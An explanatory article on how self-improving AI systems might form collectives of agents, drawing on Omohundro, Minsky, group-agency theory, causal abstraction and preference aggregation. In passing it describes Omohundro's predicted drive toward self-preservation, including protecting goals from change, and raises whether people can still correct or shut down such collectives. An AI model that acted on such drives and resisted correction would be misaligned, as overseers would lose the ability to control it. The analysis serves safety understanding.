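# How self-improving AI systems might be organised as collectives of agents, and how such collectives would behave

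## Self-improving systems and the ways in which they can be many

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, training, tools or organisation to perform better. It can be a single program or a group of agents. Developers now build AI systems from several agents that divide a task among themselves, and these agents can write one another's instructions, make tools for one another and change who does what. A collective is any set of agents that work together or share an environment, whether or not it acts as a single agent. Researchers want to know when a self-improving collective behaves like a single agent, whether its goals stay the same as it changes, and whether people can correct it. Their answers draw on economics, decision theory, older theories of the mind and experiments with language models.

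### The basic terms

An agent is a system whose actions an observer can predict well by treating it as pursuing goals. Someone who cannot read a chess program's code can still predict that it will take an undefended queen, because doing so helps it win. The definition applies regardless of how the system works inside. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro similarly defined an intelligent system in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) as one that tries to reach a goal by taking the actions most likely to reach it, whether it runs on neural networks or theorem provers.

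A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent prefers actions with a higher expected number. A traveller might give arriving on time a 10 and arriving late a 2. If the train is punctual nine days in ten, taking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. If driving gets the traveller there on time seven days in ten, its expected utility is 7.6, so the traveller takes the train. In general, the expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the agent's estimate of how likely the outcome is if it takes that action, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. The numbers become useful when goals conflict. Omohundro's example is a machine that should play both chess and checkers, and so needs a way to weigh a game of chess against a game of checkers.

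A language model by itself produces text and stops. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps. If asked to repair a web page that will not load, the agent reads the error message, edits a file, and tries the page again, repeating these steps until the page loads.

The principal is the person or body an agent acts for, as a homeowner is the principal of the estate agent who sells the house. A principal can be a group. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people and agents in one workspace, all working towards a team's shared goals.

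A lead agent splits a task and assigns the pieces to other agents, as a building contractor gives the wiring to an electrician and the pipes to a plumber. An agent that works on a task another agent gave it is called a subagent, though the word also covers any agent that forms part of a larger system. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has offered this arrangement since February 2026. Its lead agent hands work to teammates that research, debug and build in parallel while coordinating with each other (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*).

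### What self-improvement changes

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, describe a system of language-model agents as a bundle Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W}), with one ψ, C and W for each agent. The symbols correspond closely to four things that a system can improve:

- The weights (ψ) are the numbers inside the model that training sets. An agent that generates practice problems and trains on its own solutions changes its weights.
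- Code and tools (W) are the functions the model can call and the program around it. Voyager, an agent that played the game Minecraft, wrote its own small programs for skills and kept them in a growing library; *ReCreate* (2026) cites it as a leading case of automated tool learning.
- Prompts and memory (C) are the text that reaches the model before it acts. An agent might record that a certain test fails on Mondays because of a server backup, and read the note the following Monday.
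- The organisation (Γ) settles how many agents there are, who does which job and who reads whose output. A system might find that its reviewer catches more mistakes when it cannot see the writer's reasoning, and separate the two.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) divides the field in nearly the same way, into model, memory, tools and workflow. The line between code and organisation is blurred. A program that runs one agent's loop is code, but if it also decides which agents exist and who hands work to whom, it is organisation too (Gao and colleagues put control flow under Γ). The four also differ in how easily people can inspect a change. Anyone can read an edited prompt, whereas a change of weights slightly alters millions of numbers.

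One step of self-improvement is then a function *f* that takes the system Π, the record τ of what the system did and the feedback *r* on how well that went, and returns a new system: *f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′. Gao and colleagues want the *f* that yields the highest total of U over a series of tasks. U scores the system's performance. It is not an agent's utility function, and the formula does not ensure that the agents in the system pursue that score as their own goal.

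Gao and colleagues count an update as self-improvement only if it comes from the agent's own experience, has a lasting effect on its behaviour, and involves some exploration or learning that the agent starts itself. A model that thinks longer about a hard question gives a better answer, but this does not count because the model is unchanged afterwards.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection modifies itself without improving. A program that makes other programs faster can improve itself when someone runs it on its own source code, but the gains shrink with each round, from perhaps 20% to 3%, and then to nothing after a few more. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to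 get better at improving itself. Inventing a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not. Yampolskiy also finds the word "self" puzzling, because a system that changes most of its code from one generation to the next is in effect building a different system to serve the same goals. It therefore helps to speak of successors.

AI developers and governments now use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" differently from Yampolskiy, whose test is whether improvement accelerates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) likewise ties it to research that needs no human intervention. Such research might not accelerate, since a laboratory could remove every researcher from the process and still see its gains shrink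 with each round. A mixed group of people and machines, meanwhile, could speed up for years. Yampolskiy calls improvement by such a group indirect, and applies the same label to collaboration among several AI systems.

### From Good to Omohundro

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the founding argument in 1965. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage in which he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument also requires that each gain in intelligence bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system, a premise the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out.

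Good declined to speculate about what the later machines would be like. "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" he asks in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

In a September 2007 talk, preserved as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would converge on one design, whatever their builders started from. Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and he calls a trait a vulnerability if it uses these up without bringing anything the system itself values. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving between the three and paying for petrol. Someone whose probability estimates are inconsistent will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome. A theorem that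 goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s shows that a system with no such vulnerabilities must act as if it had a utility function and a set of probabilities, and always took the action with the highest expected utility. Economists call such a system a rational economic agent.

Evolution pushes animals the same way, but only in situations they encounter. Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered bumpers. A self-improving system can look for weaknesses it has not yet met, and it has a reason to repair each one. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four drives that such systems would show: efficiency, self-preservation (which includes protecting their goals from change), resource acquisition and creativity. These drives are tendencies,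 and an agent whose goals explicitly oppose one of them can go without it, though it loses something by doing so.

The theorem is much firmer than the forecast. It describes how a system without vulnerabilities acts, but it doesn't show that self-improvement will remove the vulnerabilities. Omohundro himself added that a system would repair them only where the repair did not take too many resources. His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) also concerns a particular kind of system, one with formal models of its own program, its hardware and the logic it reasons in, and he told the audience that no such system existed yet. The language-model agents of 2026 were developed differently. Gao and colleagues describe an agent as a combination of weights, context, tools and architecture, and this description includes no component for a utility function.

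Finding a vulnerability requires knowing what counts as a loss, and the agents in a collective may disagree about that. Omohundro touched on this problem in his 2008 talk, when he said that irrationality in a whole often comes from a conflict between two or more "local rationalities". His rule for dividing resources is that a system should move memory or computing time between its parts until one more unit would add the same expected utility everywhere, much as a body should balance the size of its heart against that of its lungs. This rule needs a single utility function to measure every part, so agents with different goals will have to divide resources in some other way.

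### Three ways of being many

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known account of a single mind with many parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the book's prologue, he uses the example of drinking a cup of tea while chatting with friends. One part of the mind keeps hold of the cup, another keeps the tea from spilling, a third registers thirst, and a fourth moves the cup to the lips. Minsky calls these parts "agents", though they are much simpler than what the word usually means. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes each as about the size of a subroutine in a computer program. Minsky uses the word "agency" for a society of agents that does what no single agent could. Seen from outside, many agencies each look like a single agent.

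The idea came out of engineering work in the late 1960s, when Minsky and Seymour Papert built a robot that copied towers of children's blocks and found that no single method worked well by itself. The prevailing advice, which Singh quotes from Allen Newell in 1962, was that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net", so the dispute over whether to build one agent or many is nearly as old as the field. Minsky (1988) writes in *ONR Final Report 1988* that the parts of such a system use different internal languages and cannot understand one another, so each learns to exploit the others for their effects. Other parts act as managers, which must work from summaries because the full detail would overwhelm them.

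In a team, each member is itself an agent, and all of them work toward one goal. Osmani's lead agent and its teammates are an example. A much larger one is the team Anthropic used to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026. Singh warns against picturing Minsky's society as a human community, since people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are narrow specialists. The warning applies less to language-model agents, because a subagent that tests code can also write the documentation. A team of them is more like an office than like the parts of a mind. Minsky's point about summaries still applies, though, when a lead agent reads its subagents' reports but not the work behind them.

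A population consists of agents that serve different principals. Suppose one agent is buying a used car for a student and another is selling it for a dealer. They share a marketplace, and perhaps the same underlying model, but only the student benefits from a lower price. Agents in a population can still cooperate. Omohundro imagined a weak system that scrambles its store of energy so that a conqueror could not use it, which would give a stronger system a reason to trade with it instead of conquering it.

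Real systems mix these arrangements. The dealer's agent may be a team, and each member of that team may have parts that conflict with one another. Self-improvement can also move a system from one arrangement to another, for example when subagents that keep their own memories start to act on goals the lead agent never set.

### Organisation, goal stability and control

Self-improving collectives raise three problems. Organisation concerns who decides, who sees what, and how work and resources pass between agents. Goal stability concerns whether a system's goals persist while it modifies itself, makes copies and delegates. Control concerns whether authorised people can still correct the system, change it or shut it down. Good raised the problem of control in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell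 them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this condition, but an excerpt in Gizmodo includes it. The three problems are hard to treat separately because a new division of labour can change what a collective pursues even if every agent's weights stay the same, and people who want to stop a collective have to know which agents to stop.

As of late 2026, agents do much of the work of building AI, but people still direct it. Anthropic reports that agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, though none yet builds its successor unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured the company's own coding agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. People still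 set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute. Progress also depends on what a system is improving. Agents already rewrite their own code, tools and memory and pass the changes on, according to *递归自我改进* (2026), a review of the field up to 21 November by the Chinese outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网). Direct editing of weights is still experimental. One model with 27 billion parameters gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems by rewriting its own weights, while smaller models gained nothing or were damaged.

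## When a group of agents is itself an agent

People often predict what a group will do without knowing much about its members. If a company wants to enter the Spanish market, one can expect it to hire Spanish-speaking salespeople. A group has collective agency when people can predict its behaviour in this way, by treating it as a single agent with goals. The members need not share the group's goal; most of the company's staff, for example, may work there for the wages. If a collective of AI agents has collective agency, developers who have checked every agent still need to find out what goal the group pursues.

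List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that companies, churches and states are real agents, distinct from their members. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an agent: something that works as beliefs, something that works as goals, and a capacity to pursue the goals in line with the beliefs. The case that some groups meet these conditions comes from social science, where economists explain firms and political scientists explain states with the same rational choice models they use for individuals. List argues that if a science cannot explain an entity's behaviour without a certain property, we have provisional grounds for thinking the property is real.

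The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system is an agent if and only if treating it as one successfully predicts its behaviour, and the definition of collective agency above uses the same test. List treats successful prediction only as good evidence of agency, because he thinks an agent must actually have the right internal states.

Many groups are not agents by either test. List's examples include the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, and striking workers, who act together but remain separate agents. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain and save a drowning child. They cooperate successfully, but nothing about how they are organised determines what they would have done for a child on a crumbling cliff. A rescue service, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in both cases. Pettit concludes that a group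 agent must go on pursuing its goals when circumstances change.

### The discursive dilemma

A group that acts on beliefs needs a way to form them, and the obvious way is to vote on each question. Suppose three agents review a change meant to fix a bug in a program. P is the claim that the change fixes the bug, and Q is the claim that it breaks nothing else. The group should release the change only if both are true.

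| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent, because the majority accepts P and accepts Q but rejects their conjunction. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, which generalises a paradox that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

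The group releases the change if it votes on P and Q and lets the conclusion follow, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deciding by deliberation does not settle which procedure to use. Voting on the premises can even commit a group to something that every member rejects. If there is a third condition, R, and each of the three agents doubts a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one and the group releases a change that all three agents wanted to hold back.

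Other rules besides majority voting have this problem. List and Pettit gave an early proof in 2002 that, under some further conditions, no procedure can guarantee consistent judgements if it decides the group's view on each issue only from the members' views on that issue. Pettit suggests a straw vote as the easiest repair. The members vote on each issue in turn and check the result against their earlier votes. If the votes clash, the members discuss which one to give up. The group's final judgements are then consistent, but at least one of them goes against a majority of its members. These judgements still depend on what the members think, but an observer can't work them out one issue at a time. For example, someone who asks each of the three agents whether to release the change and counts two refusals may wrongly conclude that the group will hold it back.

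Members can also vote strategically. If the group votes on the premises, agent B, which opposes the release, can block it by reporting "no" on P as well as on Q, so that P fails by two votes to one. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that explanations should not appeal to group agency at all, because the group's "belief" about P came from one member's manoeuvre. That seems too strong if the group then acts predictably on the belief, although explaining why the group holds it still requires looking at B.

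### A definition in terms of cause and effect

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define mathematically what it means to predict a group as one agent. They compare a detailed model of the many agents with a simple model that replaces them with one agent, and ask whether the two models still agree when someone intervenes.

The detailed model is a causal game, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable is a decision, a chance event or a utility. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value, and the mechanism for a decision is the agent's policy. Policies can depend on one another. In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose between opera and football. If both choose opera, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose football, the payoffs are reversed, and if they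 choose differently, neither gets anything. Three pairs of policies are stable: both always choose opera, both always choose football, or each chooses their favourite with probability 2/3.

The next ingredient is a rationality relation. For every context *c*, meaning a setting of all the other mechanisms, it lists the policies that an agent with a given utility function U might adopt. The relation that Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use is best response, under which a policy π is on the list if no alternative has higher expected utility:

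π ∈ arg max over π′ of E[U | π′, *c*]

A mechanism counts as an agent with utility function U if its policy is on the list in every context. It is a non-trivial agent if it also responds differently to the same inputs in at least two contexts. For example, a dog learns to go to the right-hand bowl when its owner starts putting the food there. A clockwork dog that always goes left could count only as a trivial agent, with a utility function that ranks going left above everything else.

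The last step is abstraction. One translation, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple model. Another, ω, does the same for interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers,

P(τ(V) | detailed model, *y*) = P(V* | simple model, ω(*y*))

where V and V* are the variables of the two models. In words, one can intervene on the many agents and then summarise what happened, or summarise the intervention first and ask what a single agent would do, and the probabilities come out the same. Imagine a government that raises a tax on a company. An analyst could simulate how every employee responds, or could ask what a profit-maximising company would do. If the answers match for this tax and for every other intervention under study, the company is a collective agent with profit as its utility. An abstraction is strong if every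 intervention in the simple model also has a counterpart in the detailed one.

Agents with exactly the same goal can fail this test. Suppose two agents each save files in either an old or a new format. Each gets 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if the formats differ. Once both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep using it indefinitely. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick the new format. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a game with these payoffs, that the pair is not a collective agent under best response, where each agent makes the best choice given what the other does. The pair becomes a collective agent if each assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt. Whether a group is a collective agent therefore depends on how its members reason about each other as well as on their goals.

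### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic algorithms are a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility rises as its prediction error falls. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but the system as a whole appears to pursue it.

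Suppose the actor packs parcels either carefully or quickly, and the reward is 1 if the customer leaves praise and 0 otherwise. Customers praise 90% of parcels that arrive intact and 20% of those that arrive broken. Careful packing gets 80% of parcels there intact, and quick packing 30%. An accurate critic then predicts:

- careful packing: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76
- quick packing: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

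The actor packs carefully because the critic's prediction is higher for careful packing. If the delivery firm improves so that 95% of quickly packed parcels arrive intact, the critic's prediction for quick packing rises to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865, and the actor switches to quick packing. A single agent that maximised praise directly would have made the same choice as the actor in each case. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities in a model of this form, so the one-agent model, with the reward as the agent's utility, is a strong abstraction.

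This solves a puzzle about incentives. A standard graphical test, applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world, which here is whether parcels arrive intact. The combined system obviously does have one, so someone who audited the two parts separately would miss it. In 2023, Kenton and colleagues had proposed treating the two as a single agent, but they did not argue for it.

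The proof assumes that the critic is right about both actions, including the one the actor does not take. In practice, a critic learns mostly from actions the actor has tried. If it still predicted that quick packing breaks most parcels, the system would go on packing carefully and lose reward, and the one-agent model would predict the wrong choice.

Jørgensen and colleagues also give conditions under which a group cannot be a non-trivial agent. The first is that none of the mechanisms behind the group's decision ever changes in response to the other mechanisms. The second is that the abstraction is strong and keeps all the different inputs to that decision distinct.

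The requirement about inputs is easy to overlook. Drivers might always stop at red and speed up at amber, while a summary model records both signals only as "not green". If the city lengthens the amber phase, the drivers will seem to have changed their policy, though none of them has. Jørgensen and colleagues present the result as a first example of its kind, and it gives little reason for confidence about agents that learn or adjust to one another.

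### Voting and degrees of agency

Exact agreement between two models is rare outside mathematics, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group approximates a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is their country's pollution and *Q* is the world total. The coefficients *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens.

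The researchers then lowered the citizens' taste for pollution, *a*, by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in a country's preferences. They tested the one-agent-per-country model on 500 new interventions against a baseline that always predicted the level of pollution without any intervention. The table shows mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

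| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as a single citizen's, so the country is exactly equivalent to one agent, and the remaining error comes from fitting the network. The median vote is more informative because the mathematics did not guarantee that it would do well. It may have helped that each country had only one number to settle, since a discursive dilemma needs several connected questions.

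Under the random-dictator rule, a randomly drawn citizen decides for the country. Each draw can bring in different preferences, and treating the country as one agent gave worse predictions than ignoring the interventions. So whether the same thousand people formed five agents or none depended on the voting rule.

### A market, a school of fish and a model with several voices

Markets look coordinated, and economists have often modelled a whole sector, such as consumers, as one "representative" person who maximises utility. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, calls this reduction unjustified and usually misleading, even when every individual in the sector does maximise utility. For example, if £100 moves from someone who would spend it on bread to someone who spends it on wine, sales of bread fall and sales of wine rise, though prices and total income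 are unchanged. A single consumer with that total income would have had no reason to buy anything different.

Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a representative agent's preferences can be a weighted average of the population's only if individual utility is linear in what each person receives, so that a tenth loaf is worth as much as the first. Even a market that behaves like one agent may be unlike anyone in it. An economy in which everyone seeks out risk can be risk-averse as a whole, according to *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences*.

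A market could still be modelled as a single consumer if that consumer's tastes changed whenever money moved between shoppers, much as the simulated tax changed each country's preferences. This might work well for a few broad interventions. But if every transfer between two shoppers needs its own adjustment, the one-agent model is no simpler than a list of the shoppers. Most markets are better described as populations, in which the buyer and seller of the student's used car remain separate agents.

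A school of fish fits the definition better. Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, tested two freshwater species, golden shiners and rummy-nose tetras, in a noisy light gradient. To the extent that a school keeps following the gradient when the experimenters change the lighting, treating it as one agent with that goal predicts where it will go. The tetras did better than the shiners, which Puckett and colleagues attribute to each tetra's innate ability to sense the gradient. Since each tetra could follow the gradient by itself, a school can have collective agency without having a goal of its own. The definition tests only whether a group acts as one agent. For AI safety, it may matter more whether the group has a goal that its members lack.

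Pettit compares flocks and insect colonies to organisms. An ant colony keeps pursuing its goals as its surroundings change, while each ant follows more or less automatic routines. In human group agents, members knowingly go along with what the group requires, though perhaps only because they need the job. Language-model agents are hard to place in either category, because a subagent can read and discuss the plan it serves but may have had no choice about joining.

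A single model can also produce several speakers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that the thoughts reasoning models write out before answering work as conversations between different perspectives. The researchers used a language model to identify the distinct voices in these texts. The voices in DeepSeek-R1's and QwQ-32B's texts varied much more in personality and expertise than those of models without this kind of reasoning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning rewards such exchanges because they help the model to reason.

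The whole model passes the test for agency, because assuming that it is trying to solve the problem predicts much of what it writes. It is less clear that the individual voices are agents. A sceptical voice would count as one if it kept pursuing its aim when the other voices changed their arguments. Identifying distinct personalities in a text does not establish this, since a novelist can give six characters different manners while pursuing only one plan. The causal account also relies on changing mechanisms separately, but the voices share all their weights, so nobody can retrain one without changing the others. Jørgensen and colleagues leave mechanisms that are not independent to future work.

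*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to detect synergy in groups of separate language-model agents. Synergy is roughly information that the agents' behaviour carries jointly but no single agent's behaviour carries alone. Detecting it helps to distinguish an integrated team from a loose collection of agents. The study found that effective groups needed both shared objectives and complementary contributions, though its results come from one task. Detecting synergy is also not enough to establish what, if anything, a group is pursuing.

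### Does every system fit some utility function?

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so the definition might seem empty. For example, if a rock's utility function assigns every outcome the same number, whatever the rock does is a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues accept the point and note that a constant utility function avoids false predictions only because it makes no real predictions.

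Their notion of a non-trivial agent is a partial answer. It excludes the rock, whose behaviour is fixed, but not a mechanism that responds haphazardly to its context, because a constant utility function makes each of those responses a best response. In his post *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of agents. A reviewer of the post sketched a stricter rule, under which a decision shows intent only if some beliefs and some utility function make it the single best choice. Constant utility functions cannot meet this condition, because they make every choice equally good.

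The reviewer's example is two players who each flip a fair coin in a game of matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player can have good reason to randomise if they think the opponent's move depends on theirs. But a single agent controlling both coins could always do at least as well by choosing the best combination outright, so the pair shows no collective intent.

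In practice, the best protection is to name the goal first and then use it to make a prediction. The claim "This system maximises praise from customers" could have turned out false when deliveries improved. In the voting study, such a test failed for random dictators, where the method that worked for the median vote did worse than the baseline. The objection is still serious against anyone who identifies a group's goal only after seeing everything it did.

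### Are the parts of a mind agents at all?

Kulveit wants a theory that represents the whole and its parts as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, and describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the larger agent gains agency by taking it from its parts. Kulveit hopes it will do for agents made of other agents what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. Kulveit also expects the first artificial general intelligence to be a composite, much as a human mind is.

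A commenter replied that modelling a human mind as several agents works very poorly, and that since Minsky the idea has been far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter expected the first general AI systems to have components with different capabilities and tendencies, but thought that treating those components as agents would explain little.

This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems. The actor and the critic are much simpler than a person, yet one can predict exactly what each does by giving it its own utility function. The speakers inside a reasoning model have not yet passed a comparable test, so the commenter may well be right about them. Teams of language-model agents differ from these speakers because each member already runs separately, with its own instructions and tools, as did the isolated test agents that formed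 an organisation in July 2026.

A whole can be an agent even if its parts are not. The abstraction that Jørgensen and colleagues define starts from mechanisms of any kind, and only the simple model has to contain an agent. A whole can also be a weaker agent than its parts. Kulveit's example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency of its own but much less than the students in it.

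## Whether parts with different preferences can act on one goal

Some theorists expect a self-improving collective to end up with a single utility function, whatever its members wanted at the start. They extend Omohundro's claim that self-improvement turns a system into a rational economic agent. They argue that a group with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, and that a self-improving group will notice this and can reorganise itself to stop it. Since only acting on one utility function would stop all the waste, they conclude that the members will merge.

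Voting can cause this waste. Suppose three agents share a computing budget and vote on which of three projects to run. The first agent ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer B to C, two prefer A to B, and two prefer C to A. If the group is running C, it will vote to switch to B, then to A, then back to C. If each switch takes an hour of computing time, the group uses three hours to return to the project it started with.

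The loop would be obvious in the group's records, and all three agents want to stop wasting those hours, so the premise that the group would notice the waste seems plausible here. The premise that it would fix the waste is less certain. The group could adopt the fixed ranking A, B, C, but then the agent that likes B best and A least would always get A. That agent may well prefer the loop, which at least runs B some of the time. The members have to agree on how much each one's preferences count before they can merge.

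### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what form the merged utility function must take. He assumed that each member maximises expected utility and that the group does too. He also assumed that the group respects unanimity: if every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group, and if every member prefers one of them, the group prefers it as well. The prospects include lotteries, and everyone agrees on the probabilities. Under these conditions the group's utility for an outcome *o* is, apart from a constant,

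U_group(*o*) = *w*₁U₁(*o*) + *w*₂U₂(*o*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*o*)

where U₁ to Uₙ are the members' utility functions and none of the weights *w* is negative.

The reason is that the group has to treat coin tosses consistently. Suppose one outcome gives two members utilities of 4 and 0, another gives them 0 and 2, and a third gives them 2 and 1. Each member is indifferent between the third outcome and a fair coin toss between the other two, so the group must be indifferent as well. A weighted sum of the members' utilities always gives this result. If the group multiplied the utilities instead, it would score both outcomes of the toss at 0 and the third outcome at 2, so it would prefer the third outcome to the toss even though no member does.

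Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Utility scales are arbitrary. An agent that scores outcomes from 0 to 100 can make the same choices as one that scores them from 0 to 1, but it would dominate an unweighted sum. Requiring efficiency doesn't determine the weights either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would serve one member better without serving another worse. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a policy can be Pareto optimal even if it serves one member and ignores the other. The members have to bargain over the weights, which will depend on what each member could get by walking away.

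A small difference in weights can greatly change how a merged system divides its resources. Suppose two agents share 100 hours of computing time, and each hour is worth as much to them as the last. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum is largest when the first agent gets all 100 hours. With equal weights, every division gives the same sum. If each agent's utility is instead the square root of its hours, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the first agent about 69 hours and the second about 31. So a merged system may share its resources, but only because extra hours become less useful to each member, since no choice of weights makes it value an even split for its own sake.

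### A committee whose members hold vetoes

Harsanyi assumed that the group maximises expected utility, which is what the argument for merging was meant to show. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) described a group that doesn't maximise expected utility but still wastes nothing. In his example, a committee of two orders a pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other only about getting mushrooms, and any change to the order needs both votes. The committee will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but it won't swap one topping for the other.

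The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. An indifferent buyer would swap pepperoni for mushroom if paid a penny, but the committee would refuse because one member would lose a preferred topping. Nobody can trick the committee into a sure loss through a series of trades, however, because every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before.

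The three agents with the computing budget could stop their loop in the same way, by requiring all three votes for every switch. One agent would then block each switch, so the group would keep its current project and lose no more hours. This undermines the claim that only a single utility function stops the waste.

Wentworth also argued the converse, that any loop-free preferences over a finite set of options are exactly those of some committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. The pizza example needs two members, and more complicated preferences may need more. An observer who sees a system avoid sure losses therefore can't conclude that it has one utility function, since a committee inside it could produce the same behaviour.

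Such a committee's choices depend on its history. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. As with the shoppers who bought bread or wine, what the market buys depends on who holds the money, which past trades determine. Wentworth suspected that human minds work more like committees than like single maximisers. He left uncertain outcomes as an open problem, and the main reply to his argument uses uncertainty.

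### Trading the vetoes away

Suppose two members each hold a veto and can keep the status quo, move to X or move to Y. The table shows what each option is worth to them.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 1 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 3 |
| Fair coin between X and Y | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Member 2 vetoes X and member 1 vetoes Y, so they keep the status quo. But both would rather toss a coin between X and Y than keep it, so they have a reason to agree before the toss to give up their vetoes and accept the result. The pair then acts like a single agent that maximises the average of their utilities, which is 1 for the status quo and 1.5 for X or Y.

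*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) uses this kind of agreement to argue against Wentworth's earlier conclusion. In its example, John and David must share a pizza. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. They never suffer a sure loss, but they can be stuck with mushroom even though those two trades would have brought them to pepperoni, which both prefer.

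John and David can solve this by each waiving one veto, with probabilities set so that neither is cheated. Suppose they expect ten chances to trade mushroom for anchovy and twenty to trade anchovy for pepperoni. John always allows the first trade, and David allows the second with probability one half. On average, ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so they eat as much anchovy as before, and ten pepperoni pizzas instead of ten mushroom ones.

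Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members can gain by signing a contract whenever the group prefers some option B to A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. They show that once no such set of options remains, a utility function can describe the group's choices. A group that keeps looking for improvements should therefore end up acting as a single utility maximiser, unless bargaining breaks down.

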